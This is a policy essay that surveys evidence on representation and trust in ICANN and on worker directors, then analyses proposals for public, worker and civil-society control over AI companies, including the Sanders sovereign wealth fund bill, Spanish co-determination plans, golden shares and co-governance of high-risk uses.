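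Members of the regional number registries elect their boards directly. Jongen, Scholte and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering the global south?*, interviewed 391 participants in the African, Asia-Pacific and Latin American registries between 2022 and 2024. The Asia-Pacific and Latin American registries had some of the highest ratings of any internet governance body. Opinions of AFRINIC, the African registry, were split between strong approval and strong disapproval. AFRINIC had no working board during those years, so its members' right to elect one was of little use. Similar voting rights can evidently coexist with very different levels of trust, depending on whether the organization functions.

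### Unequal influence and confidence

Jongen and Scholte (2022), in *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance*, used the interviews with the 467 insiders to examine whether people who see ICANN as unequal trust it less. Participants rated how far language, region, race, age and gender skewed influence, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (heavily). The averages were highest for language (2.21) and for the divide between richer and poorer regions (2.18), and lowest for gender (1.13). People in the less powerful groups were generally more troubled by these inequalities. When rating how much of a problem gender inequality was for ICANN, on a scale from 0 to 4, women averaged 1.89 and men 1.28.

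These worries had surprisingly little connection with confidence in ICANN, and only the regional divide had a statistically significant link. In the researchers' model, if one person has a 50% chance of having high or very high confidence, an otherwise similar person who sees the regional divide as one step larger has about a 39% chance. Someone who instead differs only in being one step more satisfied with ICANN's accountability has about a 78% chance. When participants explained their confidence in their own words, before the interviewers had raised the subject of inequality, only 20 of the 467 mentioned any of the five inequalities.

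The link with accountability offers some support for giving outsiders formal powers, but it is only a correlation. People who already like ICANN may rate everything about it more highly, including its accountability. *Institutional sources of legitimacy in multistakeholder global governance at ICANN*, which draws on the same interviews, found that confidence was linked to many of ICANN's institutional features, but also to people's personal and social circumstances. Better rules alone would therefore probably not win everyone over.

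The weak link between inequality and confidence may partly reflect who was available to interview. Insiders qualified only if they had attended at least three of ICANN's nine main meetings between October 2015 and June 2018, so the sample left out people who couldn't afford to travel or who came once and gave up. One participant said that people without English "don't show up". A quarter of those interviewed were white men over 40 from richer regions with advanced English, while only five people were on the less powerful side of all five divides. Those who stayed may have accepted ICANN's priorities, or may never have expected it to be equal. An organization that wants to know whether exclusion damages trust should also interview people who have stopped attending.

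### Whether binding power adds trust

None of these surveys compared binding power with advice. An experiment could do so by describing the same decision to two groups, telling one that a public body could have blocked it and the other that the body could only comment. The experiment would also need to vary whether people liked the outcome, since they may trust a process just because it gives them what they want.

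The closest experimental evidence concerns consultation. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian 2025) cites work by Arras and Braun as showing that inclusive consultation can make regulation seem more legitimate. If so, an organization may be able to gain some trust without giving up any power, which gives it a reason to stop at consultation. The finding doesn't show whether a veto would add more trust, or whether people would still trust the consultation after the organization had ignored it a few times.

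### What worker directors changed

Companies with worker directors differ from other companies in many ways, which makes it hard to isolate the directors' effect. In Norway, their employees earn more and have more stable incomes. *Do employees benefit from worker representation on corporate boards?*, which uses Norwegian administrative records, concludes that this is because these companies tend to be larger and more unionized, not because of the board seats. Among companies of similar size and union membership, worker directors made little difference.

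A change in German law allowed a better comparison. German stock corporations have a supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the executives and often has to approve large investments. Until 1994, nearly all of these corporations, whatever their size, had to reserve at least a third of the board's seats for workers' representatives. Parliament then abolished the rule for corporations founded on or after 10 August 1994, unless they had more than 500 employees, but kept it for older corporations as a last-minute compromise. Of two similar companies founded a few weeks apart, one could therefore have to keep workers' representatives on its board for decades while the other did not.

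*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) compared corporations founded in the two years before the cutoff with those founded in the two years after. It found no sign that founders delayed incorporation to avoid the rule, and the two groups were in similar industries. It also checked the results against limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed. The law changed who sat on boards. Among listed companies with fewer than 500 employees, workers held 29% of the seats in the older group and about 3% in the younger one.

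Jäger and colleagues found that worker directors had no measurable effect on wages. After accounting for differences in the people each company employed, they estimated that companies with worker directors paid between 0.4% and 2.3% more, but these estimates were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Their main comparisons ruled out an effect above about 4%. They also did not find that worker directors narrowed the pay gap within companies or increased workers' share of the company's income.

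Investment did not fall either. In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that workers with power over a company would consume its assets and that investors would stay away. The German companies with worker directors had more buildings, machinery and other fixed assets per worker. The estimated difference is roughly 56% to 80%, but the estimates are very imprecise, and some versions of the comparison are consistent with no increase. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the large fall Jensen and Meckling expected.

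Finland introduced worker representation in 1991 for companies with at least 150 employees. In *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, Jäger and Schoefer (2026) review their study with Jarkko Harju, which found small increases in wages, larger gains in productivity and no harm to the companies. Finnish companies and workers negotiate the form of representation, which often amounts to sharing information. Jäger and Schoefer suspect that this gentler arrangement may be why productivity improved. They also describe a comparison of 14 European democracies between 1960 and 2019 that found no significant effect on wages or economic growth, though a modest effect could easily go undetected in country-level data.

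Labor relations are more hostile in France than in Germany or Finland, so French evidence helps show whether these results depend on cooperation between workers and employers. *A Seat at the Table* (Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke, 2025) studied a 2015 French requirement for worker directors in companies with more than 1,000 employees. According to Jäger and Schoefer, the results were similar to those in Germany and Finland.

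Two other French studies suggest that a director's influence depends on access to the committees where much of a board's work happens. *Labor empowerment in corporate boards* (Harnay, Manseri and Rebérioux, 2025) found that worker directors had limited access to committees and no significant effect on company performance. But *Board-level employee representation and corporate sustainability* (Cavaco, Crifo and Reberioux, 2025) found that worker directors made companies more likely to tie executives' pay to social and environmental goals, especially when they sat on the committee that sets executive pay. This is the clearest example in these studies of constituency directors changing a particular board decision, and a study of only wages or profits would have missed it.

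### How far workers resemble users

Jäger and Schoefer give three reasons why worker directors have had limited effects. Workers almost always hold a minority of seats, so shareholders can outvote them. Many European employers already consult their staff informally. Unions, labor law and cooperative habits may already have dealt with many of the problems that worker directors would otherwise take up.

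A few directors representing users or the public on a company's board would face the same minority problem. The other two reasons would apply much less, because users have nothing like a union or a works council (the elected body that represents staff in many German workplaces). User directors might therefore find more to change, but they would have less help in changing it. German worker directors often sit on the works council too, so they know what is happening inside the company and what their colleagues want. They also have the support of people who can organize and, if necessary, strike.

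Users are harder to represent than workers, as the tiny turnout in Facebook's last ballot suggests. Most users care only a little about any one service, and they may disagree about what they want from it. People who don't use a technology but are affected by it have even less in common, and may not know that a company's decision has harmed them. The worker studies are therefore better evidence about seats for an AI company's employees than about seats for the public.

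They weaken the claim that any outsider on a board will deter investment. But they mostly concern directors with a third of the seats or fewer, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if outsiders had a majority.

### Answerable to everyone, answerable to no one

Some opponents of outside representation accept that companies affect many people but think that serving all of them would let directors escape accountability. In *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991), Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued that a manager who must serve both shareholders and the community is in practice accountable to neither. The manager can blame low profits on protecting the community and blame harm to the community on the need for profits. Shareholders also disagree among themselves, but the share price gives them a rough common measure of success.

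Jonathan Koppell made a related criticism of ICANN in *Pathologies of Accountability* (2005). People wanted ICANN to be accountable in incompatible ways, such as obeying its overseers, following its rules and responding to its users. Koppell argued that an organization that tries to meet all of these demands may swing between them and satisfy nobody.

The objection works well against laws that merely allow directors to consider other people's interests. In *A Democratic Participation Model for Corporate Governance*, Hayden and Bodie (2025) report that thirty American states have such laws, none of which gives workers or communities a remedy if directors ignore their interests. Hayden and Bodie favor having shareholders share the vote with other groups. A group should qualify if its members have a strong interest in the company and the company can identify them accurately and manageably. Employees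 fit this description fairly well, because a payroll shows who they are, but the general public does not.

Dividing a board among constituencies makes individual directors more accountable to particular groups, but it can make the whole board harder to hold responsible. Workers can vote out a director they elected, but the board makes decisions collectively. If worker and shareholder directors compromise on a bad plan, each side can blame the other.

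### The consent of the governed

People who see representation as a right can accept all of this and still want it. In *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that if citizens are entitled to govern the state democratically, workers are entitled to govern companies in the same way, since companies also make decisions that people have to obey. On this view, the lack of any effect on German wages does not weaken the case for representation, just as a failure to raise incomes would not justify abolishing elections.

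According to *Worker participation and social democracy in France* (2026), a French government advisory body recently concluded, similarly, that economic efficiency alone could not justify more worker directors and that the case must also rest on social democracy.

A worker who dislikes a company's decisions can resign and a user can close an account, whereas citizens cannot so easily leave a state. This is the usual reply, and it is a better argument against seats for users, who can often switch to a competitor, than against seats for workers, who may lose their income or have to move. It does not apply to people who never chose to deal with the company, such as someone harmed by a dangerous AI system they never used. Consent therefore gives the strongest claim to the people who are hardest to identify and organize.

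Most internet users have never heard of ICANN and had no part in choosing the people who represent them there. The Empowered Community may still protect their interests, but a seat filled on their behalf does not amount to consent, so ICANN cannot reasonably claim that they have agreed to its authority.

### The right to object

Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, start from the fact that people disagree about what the public interest requires. They doubt that a company can settle this disagreement by asking a group to reach consensus, particularly if the company picks the questions and decides which answers to accept. Agreement within the group may also hide that some people were absent or unwilling to speak. Cohen and Suzor therefore want people outside a company to be able to challenge its decisions together. This requires that outsiders can organize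 and get information from independent sources, and that the company does not hold all the power.

This approach answers much of the objection about many masters, because it does not require directors to weigh every interest perfectly or anyone to find one representative for the whole public. A group that thinks a decision has harmed it can object, and the directors then have to defend the decision. They may still blame competing interests, but they have to do so in front of people who know the subject and can point out what the directors left out.

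ICANN only partly meets these conditions. Its constituencies are organized and can seek independent review, but ICANN refused to release documents about the sale of .org, and ALAC could not even get a forum on the pause in reviews.

More opportunities to object can also bring more obstruction, as AFRINIC's years of litigation show. Organizations can limit this by making it easy to force a discussion but much harder to stop a decision. For example, ICANN could let any one Decisional Participant call a forum while still requiring three to cancel a bylaw change. Under that rule, ALAC would have had its forum in 2026, and the other participants could still have let the amendment stand.

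## Proposals to seat the public, workers and civil society on AI company boards

In 2016, Sam Altman told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI was looking for a way to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. In 2023, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called for directors who would represent society. OpenAI has adopted neither idea. Later proposals are more detailed and differ on whether the new power should go to the government, to workers or to a mixture of groups.

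### What became of Altman's and Bengio's ideas

By 2023 Altman had a different version. According to The New Atlantis' *Sam Altman Doesn’t Want To Be Your AI King*, he told ABC News that representatives of major governments and trusted international institutions might write a document saying what AI systems should and should not do, which developers would then follow. Ordinary people would vote only for their governments.

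The essay raises doubts about both versions, because public deliberation is slow and people are bad at judging things they have not yet seen. Its example is an imagined summit in 1712 on the future of the first successful steam engine, where the inventor, several monarchs and a sample of peasants would have been unlikely to foresee the Industrial Revolution. This is a good argument against setting permanent rules, but a weaker one against a board that meets regularly and can revise its decisions.

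OpenAI never created the elected board. In May 2024 it formed a safety committee that included Altman and other directors. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sam Altman, then and now*, put the announcement next to Altman's 2016 remark and asked what had happened to the "wide swaths of the world" who were supposed to elect the board. Today the directors of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, fill vacancies on their board themselves.

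In December 2023, soon after OpenAI's board had dismissed and reinstated Altman, Bengio said he wanted independent directors to represent the interests of society (Milmo, 2023, *'Guardrails are missing' AI firms need democratic oversight, says top expert*). The Corporate Governance Institute's *Boards of AI companies* quotes him as saying that such directors could see what was going on and act "in a way different from the regulators". A director may be present when a company makes a decision that a regulator would often learn about only afterwards.

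The Institute, which trains directors, agreed that AI companies' boards should be more representative, but expected members of the public to disrupt a board of executives and experts before bringing any benefit. Hinks (2023) reported in *Avoiding AI catastrophe is ‘beyond corporate governance’* that a Harvard expert thought corporate governance could not handle catastrophic risks and that public governance was inevitable. Bengio could accept much of this, since a company can have public directors and still be regulated.

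Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has since let the public choose a director. Bengio later founded a nonprofit AI developer, LawZero. According to Content Engine, its board includes Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and a former chief executive of Rolls-Royce, and the first member of its advisory council was a former prime minister of Sweden. The public did not choose these people either, though they may serve it well.

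### What the Sanders bill would do

The most ambitious American proposal would make the federal government half-owner of the AI industry. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on 18 June 2026. The bill would create a government-owned investment fund, like the one in which Norway saves its oil money, by taxing AI companies in stock instead of cash.

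Each company would issue new shares until the Treasury held 50% of its stock. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from a center-right think tank, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones rather than hand over 50 existing ones, which would halve the existing owners' stake. The new shares must include every class of stock in the same proportions as before, even if the company's charter forbids this.

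Sanders describes the tax as "one-time", but a company would owe matching shares whenever it issued more stock, including to employees. The government's share would therefore never fall below half, though it could rise. If a company with 200 shares bought back 20 from private owners, the government would hold 100 of the remaining 180, or 56%.

The tax would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. That would include chipmakers such as Nvidia as well as developers such as OpenAI. A company with other lines of business, such as Google, would have 90 days to separate out its AI business, and the government would take its half of that business only.

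A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, subject to Senate confirmation. The Senate majority leader would write the lists for the chair and for the commissioners representing labor, AI expertise, and public safety or national security. The speaker of the House would write those for the vice-chair and for the commissioners with experience in managing public investments and in privacy. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. They would serve five-year terms, could not own stock in AI companies, and could not work for an AI company for five years after leaving.

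The commission would vote the government's shares and use them to put as many directors as it could on each company's board. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, an opinion piece published earlier that month, Sanders had promised the government "equal representation" on each board. The bill could give it more. In many companies the candidates with the most votes win the seats, and some shareholders never vote, so an owner with half the votes could often fill the whole board.

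The bill's effect would be harder to predict at companies with special classes of stock. At Anthropic, for example, a trust holds a single special share that lets it elect four of the seven directors. If the company had to issue a second share of that class to the government, neither holder could outvote the other, and the bill has no rule for what would happen if they disagreed.

The bill would require the government's directors to pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It would release them from the usual duty to put the company first, let them pursue these goals "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company", and bar shareholders from suing them for it.

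As of mid-August 2026, Sanders was the bill's only sponsor, and it had not advanced since the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee on the day he introduced it, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders will have to introduce it again.

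### The sponsor's case and his critics

Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from humanity's books, journalism, art and computer code, mostly without asking or paying, so the public should own part of the result. He also wants the public to have control, and said in his office's statement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down".

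The argument about shared knowledge supports sharing the money better than it supports this form of control. Much of the writing that AI models learn from comes from people outside the United States, and the bill would give them neither payments nor a say in the commission. The case for control is stronger if it rests on the harm AI might do to people who have no vote in the companies, but that argument also applies to people abroad.

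Sanders estimates that the fund would start with about $7 trillion of stock. An annual payout of 5% would come to $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American. He told reporters that the money would come from the companies' dividends, but acknowledged that many AI companies do not yet make a profit. Few technology companies pay dividends anywhere near 5% of their market value.

Sanders also told the Associated Press (2026) that the public would not lose money if AI stocks crashed. The government would not have paid for the shares, and the bill forbids it to use the fund to rescue a failing company. But people who relied on the annual payments would notice if they shrank, and this might affect how the commission used its votes. If stopping a profitable product meant smaller checks the next year, the commissioners could expect complaints from the people they were trying to protect.

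The American Action Forum thinks the plan would damage competition. A company with government directors might use them to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors, or for favorable treatment in bidding for federal contracts. The company's other directors might defer to the government for fear of retaliation. The think tank also expects fewer new products. Sanders would presumably accept some of that loss, since he wants the public to be able to slow AI down.

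The bill also creates a bad incentive at its threshold. A company with $199 million in AI sales would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half its stock. Some companies would stop growing or split to stay below it. Investors in young companies would pay less for shares if they expected the government to halve their stake later.

The American Action Forum's most persuasive objection is that one commission would have directors at every large AI company. American law generally bars the same person from sitting on the boards of two competitors, because the companies might stop competing. The bill forbids the commission to use its votes in a way that coordinates competing companies, but the think tank asks how anyone could enforce this when all the government's directors have the same goals.

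The bill's ban on coordination might also prevent the commission from slowing down the whole industry, which is a large part of what Sanders wants it to do. Suppose the commission decided that nobody should release models with a certain dangerous ability until better safeguards existed. If its directors at five competing companies all voted to wait, they would arguably violate the ban by coordinating the companies' conduct. If only one company waited, its competitors could release their models anyway.

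Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute argues that a government that buys from AI companies, taxes them and investigates them cannot remain neutral if it also owns them, as Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. DeHaven adds that Norway and Alaska built their funds on natural resources that already belonged to the state. Sanders would reply that human knowledge is a public resource too, but that does not answer the point about neutrality, because a prosecutor with a strong case against an AI company would still be threatening the value of a government investment.

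This concern extends beyond Sanders. President Trump's administration has taken direct stakes in more than a dozen companies, according to American Action Forum, and in June 2026 Trump spoke of giving the American public "pieces" of the AI industry. OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund in April, but when Sanders met Altman, the two still disagreed widely about how much of the companies the public should own.

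### Would the bill empower the public or the president?

The bill would limit what a president could do alone. The president would have to choose commissioners from lists drawn up by others, could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and would need the Senate's consent for replacements. Commissioners' terms are longer than a president's, so a new president might have to work with a predecessor's choices. The commission would have to publish its votes at least every three months, so journalists and voters could see how it had used the public's shares.

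These limits would be weakest when one party controlled the White House and both houses of Congress. The president's allies would then write all seven lists. For most seats they would have to consult a committee's senior members from both parties, but they could ignore the advice. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, but the party in power could fill the other three seats with independents who shared its views.

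The lists would matter more when different parties controlled the Senate and the White House. The bill does not specify how many names each list must contain, so a congressional leader could submit a single name and in effect make the choice. The president might then delay, or the Senate might refuse to confirm anyone. The bill gives the president 30 days to nominate someone but sets no deadline for the Senate, and it has no provision for how the commission should work with several seats empty.

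The protection against dismissal may not last either. Since 2020 the US Supreme Court has repeatedly sided with presidents who wanted to remove officials with similar protection. If it did so again, a president could dismiss commissioners over how they voted. The commission would also have to manage the fund in consultation with the secretary of labor, whom the president can already dismiss at will.

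Members of the public would have no direct power. They could not elect a commissioner, petition for a vote or sue a director who ignored public safety. Even the labor commissioner would come from the Senate majority leader's list, and unions would have no formal role in writing it. One clause requires an annual report on the positions of "each commissioner serving on the board of directors" of an AI company, but another bars members of those boards from being commissioners. The public might therefore never get a proper account of what the government's directors had done.

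The bill would therefore transfer power to federal politicians, especially to the president when the president's party controlled Congress. Sanders told reporters that the commission's decisions "will be accountable to the public". Voters do elect the politicians who would choose the commissioners, but they rarely base their votes on commission appointments. A version closer to Sanders's stated aim could let unions choose the labor commissioner and fill some of the other seats by lot.

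### Spain's proposals for workers

Spain's constitution requires the authorities to promote workers' participation in companies and to help them become owners. The Spanish labor ministry asked a group of academics how to do this, and the group reported in February 2026. *Towards a Right to Shape AI*, a later booklet by the International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work, sets out the proposals that matter most for AI.

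One proposal would give workers a third of the board seats in companies with 50 to 1,000 employees, and half in larger ones. The workforce would elect these directors, who would have the same rights and duties as other directors, including access to strategic information and a place on board committees. Companies could instead agree with their workers to give the works council a voting weight equal to the board's.

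The committee cites Germany as the model for larger companies, but most large German companies do not give workers full equality with shareholders. Workers have half the seats on the supervisory board, but the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who breaks ties. Full equality applies in coal, iron and steel, where a neutral extra member prevents deadlock. The Spanish booklet mentions no such member, so a large company with an evenly divided board might be unable to make a decision.

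Another proposal concerns decisions to introduce AI at work. It draws on a theory by the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras, a member of the committee, who compares a company to a state with a two-chamber parliament. Shareholders would have one chamber and workers the other, and a decision would need a majority in each. Like Robert Dahl, Ferreras bases her theory on the consent of the governed.

The committee would apply this dual majority through European Works Councils. These bodies represent staff in companies with at least 1,000 employees in the European Union, including at least 150 in each of two member states. They currently have a right to be informed and consulted. Both the company's board and its European Works Council would have to approve AI systems for recruitment, monitoring, evaluation, customer service and other parts of working life. The company would pay for two experts a year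 to advise the council, one of them on AI. In Spain, ordinary works councils would get a similar veto.

If both proposals applied to the same company, workers would have considerably more power than shareholders over AI at work. Suppose five of the company's ten directors represented workers. Management would need six votes to get a plan through the board, so at least one worker director would have to agree. The plan would then need a majority of the works council. Workers could therefore block it on the board or in the works council, while shareholders could block it only on the board.

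This veto concerns AI that companies use on their own workers. A bank's staff could stop the bank from buying a system to rank job applicants, but they could not stop the developer from selling it to other banks. The proposal for board seats would matter more at an AI developer, because the board can decide what the company releases. But most leading developers are American, and Spain cannot decide who sits on their boards in the United States.

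The committee also wants companies to identify everyone whose labor they depend on, including people they do not employ. For AI companies, this means data workers, who label images, rate a model's answers and remove violent material from its training data. Many work for contractors in poorer countries. The committee calls them "labor investors" and wants companies to disclose who they are and eventually include them in worker representation.

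Counting data workers fairly would be difficult. Suppose an AI company has 5,000 employees who work 40 hours a week, and 50,000 data workers who each spend four hours a week on its projects. With one vote per person, data workers would have 91% of the votes. If votes were proportional to hours worked, the two groups would have equal shares. Many data workers also work for several AI companies through the same contractor, and might not know which company a task is for.

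The committee admits that identifying all these people would be "immensely difficult" and expects companies to resist. It also suggests that people who produce data for AI companies without pay should count as workers. That could include nearly anyone who has written online, so worker representation would also lack a usable list of voters.

The committee suggests encouraging companies to go beyond the legal minimum by lowering taxes for those that give workers more power and raising them for those that do not. Access to subsidies and public contracts could also depend on how much power a company gives its workers. Spain already taxes new companies at 15% instead of the usual 25%, so different rates would not be new. A company could still decide that keeping control was worth the extra tax.

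The committee expects worker directors to improve innovation, trust and pay equality, and to bring workers' ethical views into decisions about AI. However, the German study of corporations founded around 1994 found no sign that worker directors narrowed pay gaps. Employees may well be the first to learn that a model is unsafe. But many employees at leading AI companies also own stock, and when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in 2023, nearly all employees took his side. Data workers own no stock, so including them might make worker directors more willing to oppose a profitable release.

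### The Collective Intelligence Project's designs

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* proposes several designs that AI companies could adopt voluntarily. The project is a nonprofit that studies how the public could help govern technology.

One design gives employees stock with extra votes. When the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks went public in 2021, it gave employees shares with ten times the votes of ordinary shares. At that ratio, employees who own about 9.1% of a company's stock have a majority of the votes. Founders and executives are usually employees too, so unless the rules exclude them, they may hold most of the employee votes. The Collective Intelligence Project warns that employees may lack the information to decide well, and that a small group that stands to become rich cannot be relied on to protect the public.

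Another design is a stakeholder council of experts and members of the public who serve in rotation. The company could refer its most divisive questions to the council, such as what a model may say about a contested political subject. The council's decisions might be binding or only advisory. It could have a seat on the board, or a contract like that of Meta's Oversight Board, whose appointed experts review Meta's decisions about users' posts. Separate juries of experts could score the severity of a model's social harms when its developers disagreed.

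With a single board seat, the council would get information and a chance to argue, but the other six members could outvote it. A binding contract would give the council more power over the questions the contract covered, but the company would choose those questions when it signed and could leave out the ones it cared about most.

The designs also include two ways to protect a company's purpose from its investors. A perpetual purpose trust can own the company and run it for a stated aim instead of for any person's benefit. The clothing company Patagonia adopted this structure to protect its environmental mission. An outside organization can instead hold a golden share, which lets it block certain actions that would violate the mission but gives it no other control.

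A purpose trust would be hard to introduce at a large AI company. The Collective Intelligence Project notes that a company owned by such a trust usually needs positive cash flow before it can raise money, whereas leading AI developers spend huge sums on computing. Investors are also wary of these trusts, and existing shareholders would have to agree to give up control. They would give up less with a golden share, which affects only a specified list of actions.

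None of these designs requires a new law, so a willing company could start soon. But companies can also ignore them, or adopt only the mildest versions.

### Binding co-governance for high-risk uses

*The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) proposes giving outsiders power over particular uses of AI instead of seats on a company's board. It is concerned with harm to democracy, such as election propaganda, mass surveillance and governments' dependence on a few AI companies.

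One proposed framework gives the public more power over riskier uses of AI. For low-risk uses, companies and governments would consult the public through hearings and comment periods. Medium-risk uses would require structured discussion, for example in citizen panels. For high-risk uses, outside groups would share the decision, with vetoes and a right of appeal.

Sahoo and Chhawacharia list seven groups that should take part: technical practitioners, academic researchers, elected representatives, civil society organizations, industry, affected communities and international partners. They do not say whether each group would have its own veto. If each did, safe systems would often be rejected. If every group independently had a 95% chance of approving a safe system, the chance that all seven would approve it would be 0.95⁷, or about 70%.

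They propose introducing the framework over six years. In the first two, towns and cities would test it on political chatbots and content moderation systems. In the next two, automated political advertising, synthetic news and chatbots aimed at voters would need a risk assessment. Committees drawn from different groups could then order changes to a system, restrict it or shut it down. Later stages would extend the rules to medium-risk uses and let local boards oversee systems with mainly local effects.

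Appeals are a strength of this framework because they would let people outside a company challenge its decisions, as Cohen and Suzor recommend. The Sanders bill has no comparable procedure. A committee that can shut down a system also does not need a majority on the company's board.

But much depends on who assigns the risk level. A company that persuaded officials to treat its product as medium-risk would face a citizen panel instead of a veto. Sahoo and Chhawacharia acknowledge that their methods for identifying legitimate community representatives are unclear, and that they have limited means of making powerful companies comply. Deliberation may also cost more than some organizations can afford. Without a law behind the framework, outsiders could not enforce a veto.

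### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Who is represented | Who selects | Power | Legal handle | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's elected board (2016) | People around the world | Voters | Unspecified | None | No electoral roll or rules |
| Bengio's public directors (2023) | Society | Unspecified | A voice and a vote on the board | Unspecified | Directors who represent nobody in particular |
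| Sanders bill | The American public | President and Congress | Half of all shares, and at least some directors | Federal statute | Control by the party in power |
| Spanish worker directors | Employees, perhaps later data workers | The workforce | A third or half of the board | National company law | Deadlock, or workers who favor growth |
| Spanish dual majority | Workers subject to AI systems | Employees | Veto over AI at work | European and national labor law | No control over products sold to others |
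| Employee voting stock | Employees | Employees, as shareholders | Possible majority of votes | Special share class | Founders and wealthy employees dominate |
| Stakeholder council | Experts and members of the public | Depends on the company's rules | A board seat, or decisions on agreed questions | Charter or contract | The company limits the questions |
| Golden share | A stated mission | The organization holding the share | Veto over listed actions | Special share class | Disputes over what the list covers |
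| Co-governance of high-risk uses | Seven kinds of groups | Unclear | Veto, appeal and shutdown | Regulation, not yet written | Disputed representatives and weak enforcement |

Most of the proposals that grant the strongest powers need a new law. Employee voting stock is a partial exception because it can bind a company firmly once issued, but it gives power to insiders.

### One dangerous release under two designs

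Suppose an AI company has finished a new model. The company's tests suggest that the model could help someone with basic training make a dangerous pathogen, but the managers believe that their filters will block such requests. A competitor plans to release a similar model soon, and the managers want to release theirs first, in two weeks.

Suppose the company has ten directors and the government chose five of them under the Sanders bill. The commission could not stop the release by voting its shares, because shareholders normally vote on directors, mergers and charter changes, not on products. The decision would depend on the government's directors.

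Those directors would first have to learn about the test results. If the company's rules let managers release models without board approval, the board might not discuss this one. Once the directors knew, they could demand a meeting and propose a delay. They would be well protected legally, because public safety is one of their five goals and shareholders could not sue them for putting it first.

If the board split five to five, the proposal to delay the release would fail and the managers could go ahead. If the company already required board approval for every release, the same tie would block the release. The government's directors would therefore do better to ask for that rule long before a dangerous model appeared, though they would need the support of at least one other director.

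The commission could also try to replace the directors who had voted for the release. Delaware companies must normally give shareholders at least ten days' notice of a meeting, so this would take most of the two weeks even if the commission acted at once. Meanwhile, the president might declare that the country needed the model to stay ahead of China. The commissioners could legally ignore this, but those who hoped for another term would have a reason not to.

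Even if the government's directors won the vote, the competitor might still release its model the following week. The government would have directors on its board too, but if the commission told both sets of directors to vote for a delay, it would risk breaking the ban on coordination.

Under the golden share design, a nonprofit specializing in biological security might hold the share. The company's charter would let the nonprofit block the release of any model that "materially increases" the ability of untrained people to make biological weapons. The charter would also require the company to give the nonprofit its test results 14 days before a release. Without that requirement, the nonprofit might not learn about the danger until it was too late to block the release.

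The nonprofit's experts could read the results, ask for further tests and block the release within days, without having to persuade any directors. The nonprofit would own no shares, so it would not profit if the model sold well, and no president would have appointed it. It might depend on donations, so the charter should forbid it to take money from the company or its competitors.

The company could reply that the model with its filters did not materially increase anyone's abilities, because the filters would stop dangerous requests. The nonprofit might answer that users often find ways around filters. Both readings of the charter are reasonable, so a court might have to choose between them. The nonprofit would have no power over a different danger, such as a model that was very good at breaking into computers, whereas the government's directors under the Sanders bill could object to any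 threat to public safety.

The charter would also have to specify whether the company could release the model during the lawsuit. If the company had to wait, a mistaken claim by the nonprofit could delay a safe product for months. If it didn't have to wait and published the model for anyone to download, thousands of people might have copies before the nonprofit could win its case.

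## Proposals for citizens' assemblies and standards bodies above AI companies

A public director or a golden share may stop one company from releasing a dangerous model, but its competitors can still release theirs. Some reformers therefore want an authority that covers all the leading developers at once. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes a similar argument from Anthropic, that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider deliberation that is missing.

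Many people inside the industry share this worry. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress and promised independent evaluators ongoing access to the company's systems similar to what an employee has. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI within hours.

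### The race as a stag hunt

In 2026, Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, published *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. It describes one race among American companies and another between the United States and China. The companies can use the second race as an excuse for the first by saying that China will win if they slow down.

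Landemore and Tang think this race is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often describe such races. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. In a stag hunt, a game based on a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. If one leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. They would all rather have the stag, so a hunter leaves only after he stops trusting the others to stay.

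Suppose two companies each decide whether to slow down or race, and the table gives the value of each outcome to the first company.

| First company's choice | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If the first company thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Slowing down is better only if p is above two-thirds. With four rivals acting independently, any of which could spoil the outcome by racing, the company would need to be slightly more than 90% sure that each will slow down.

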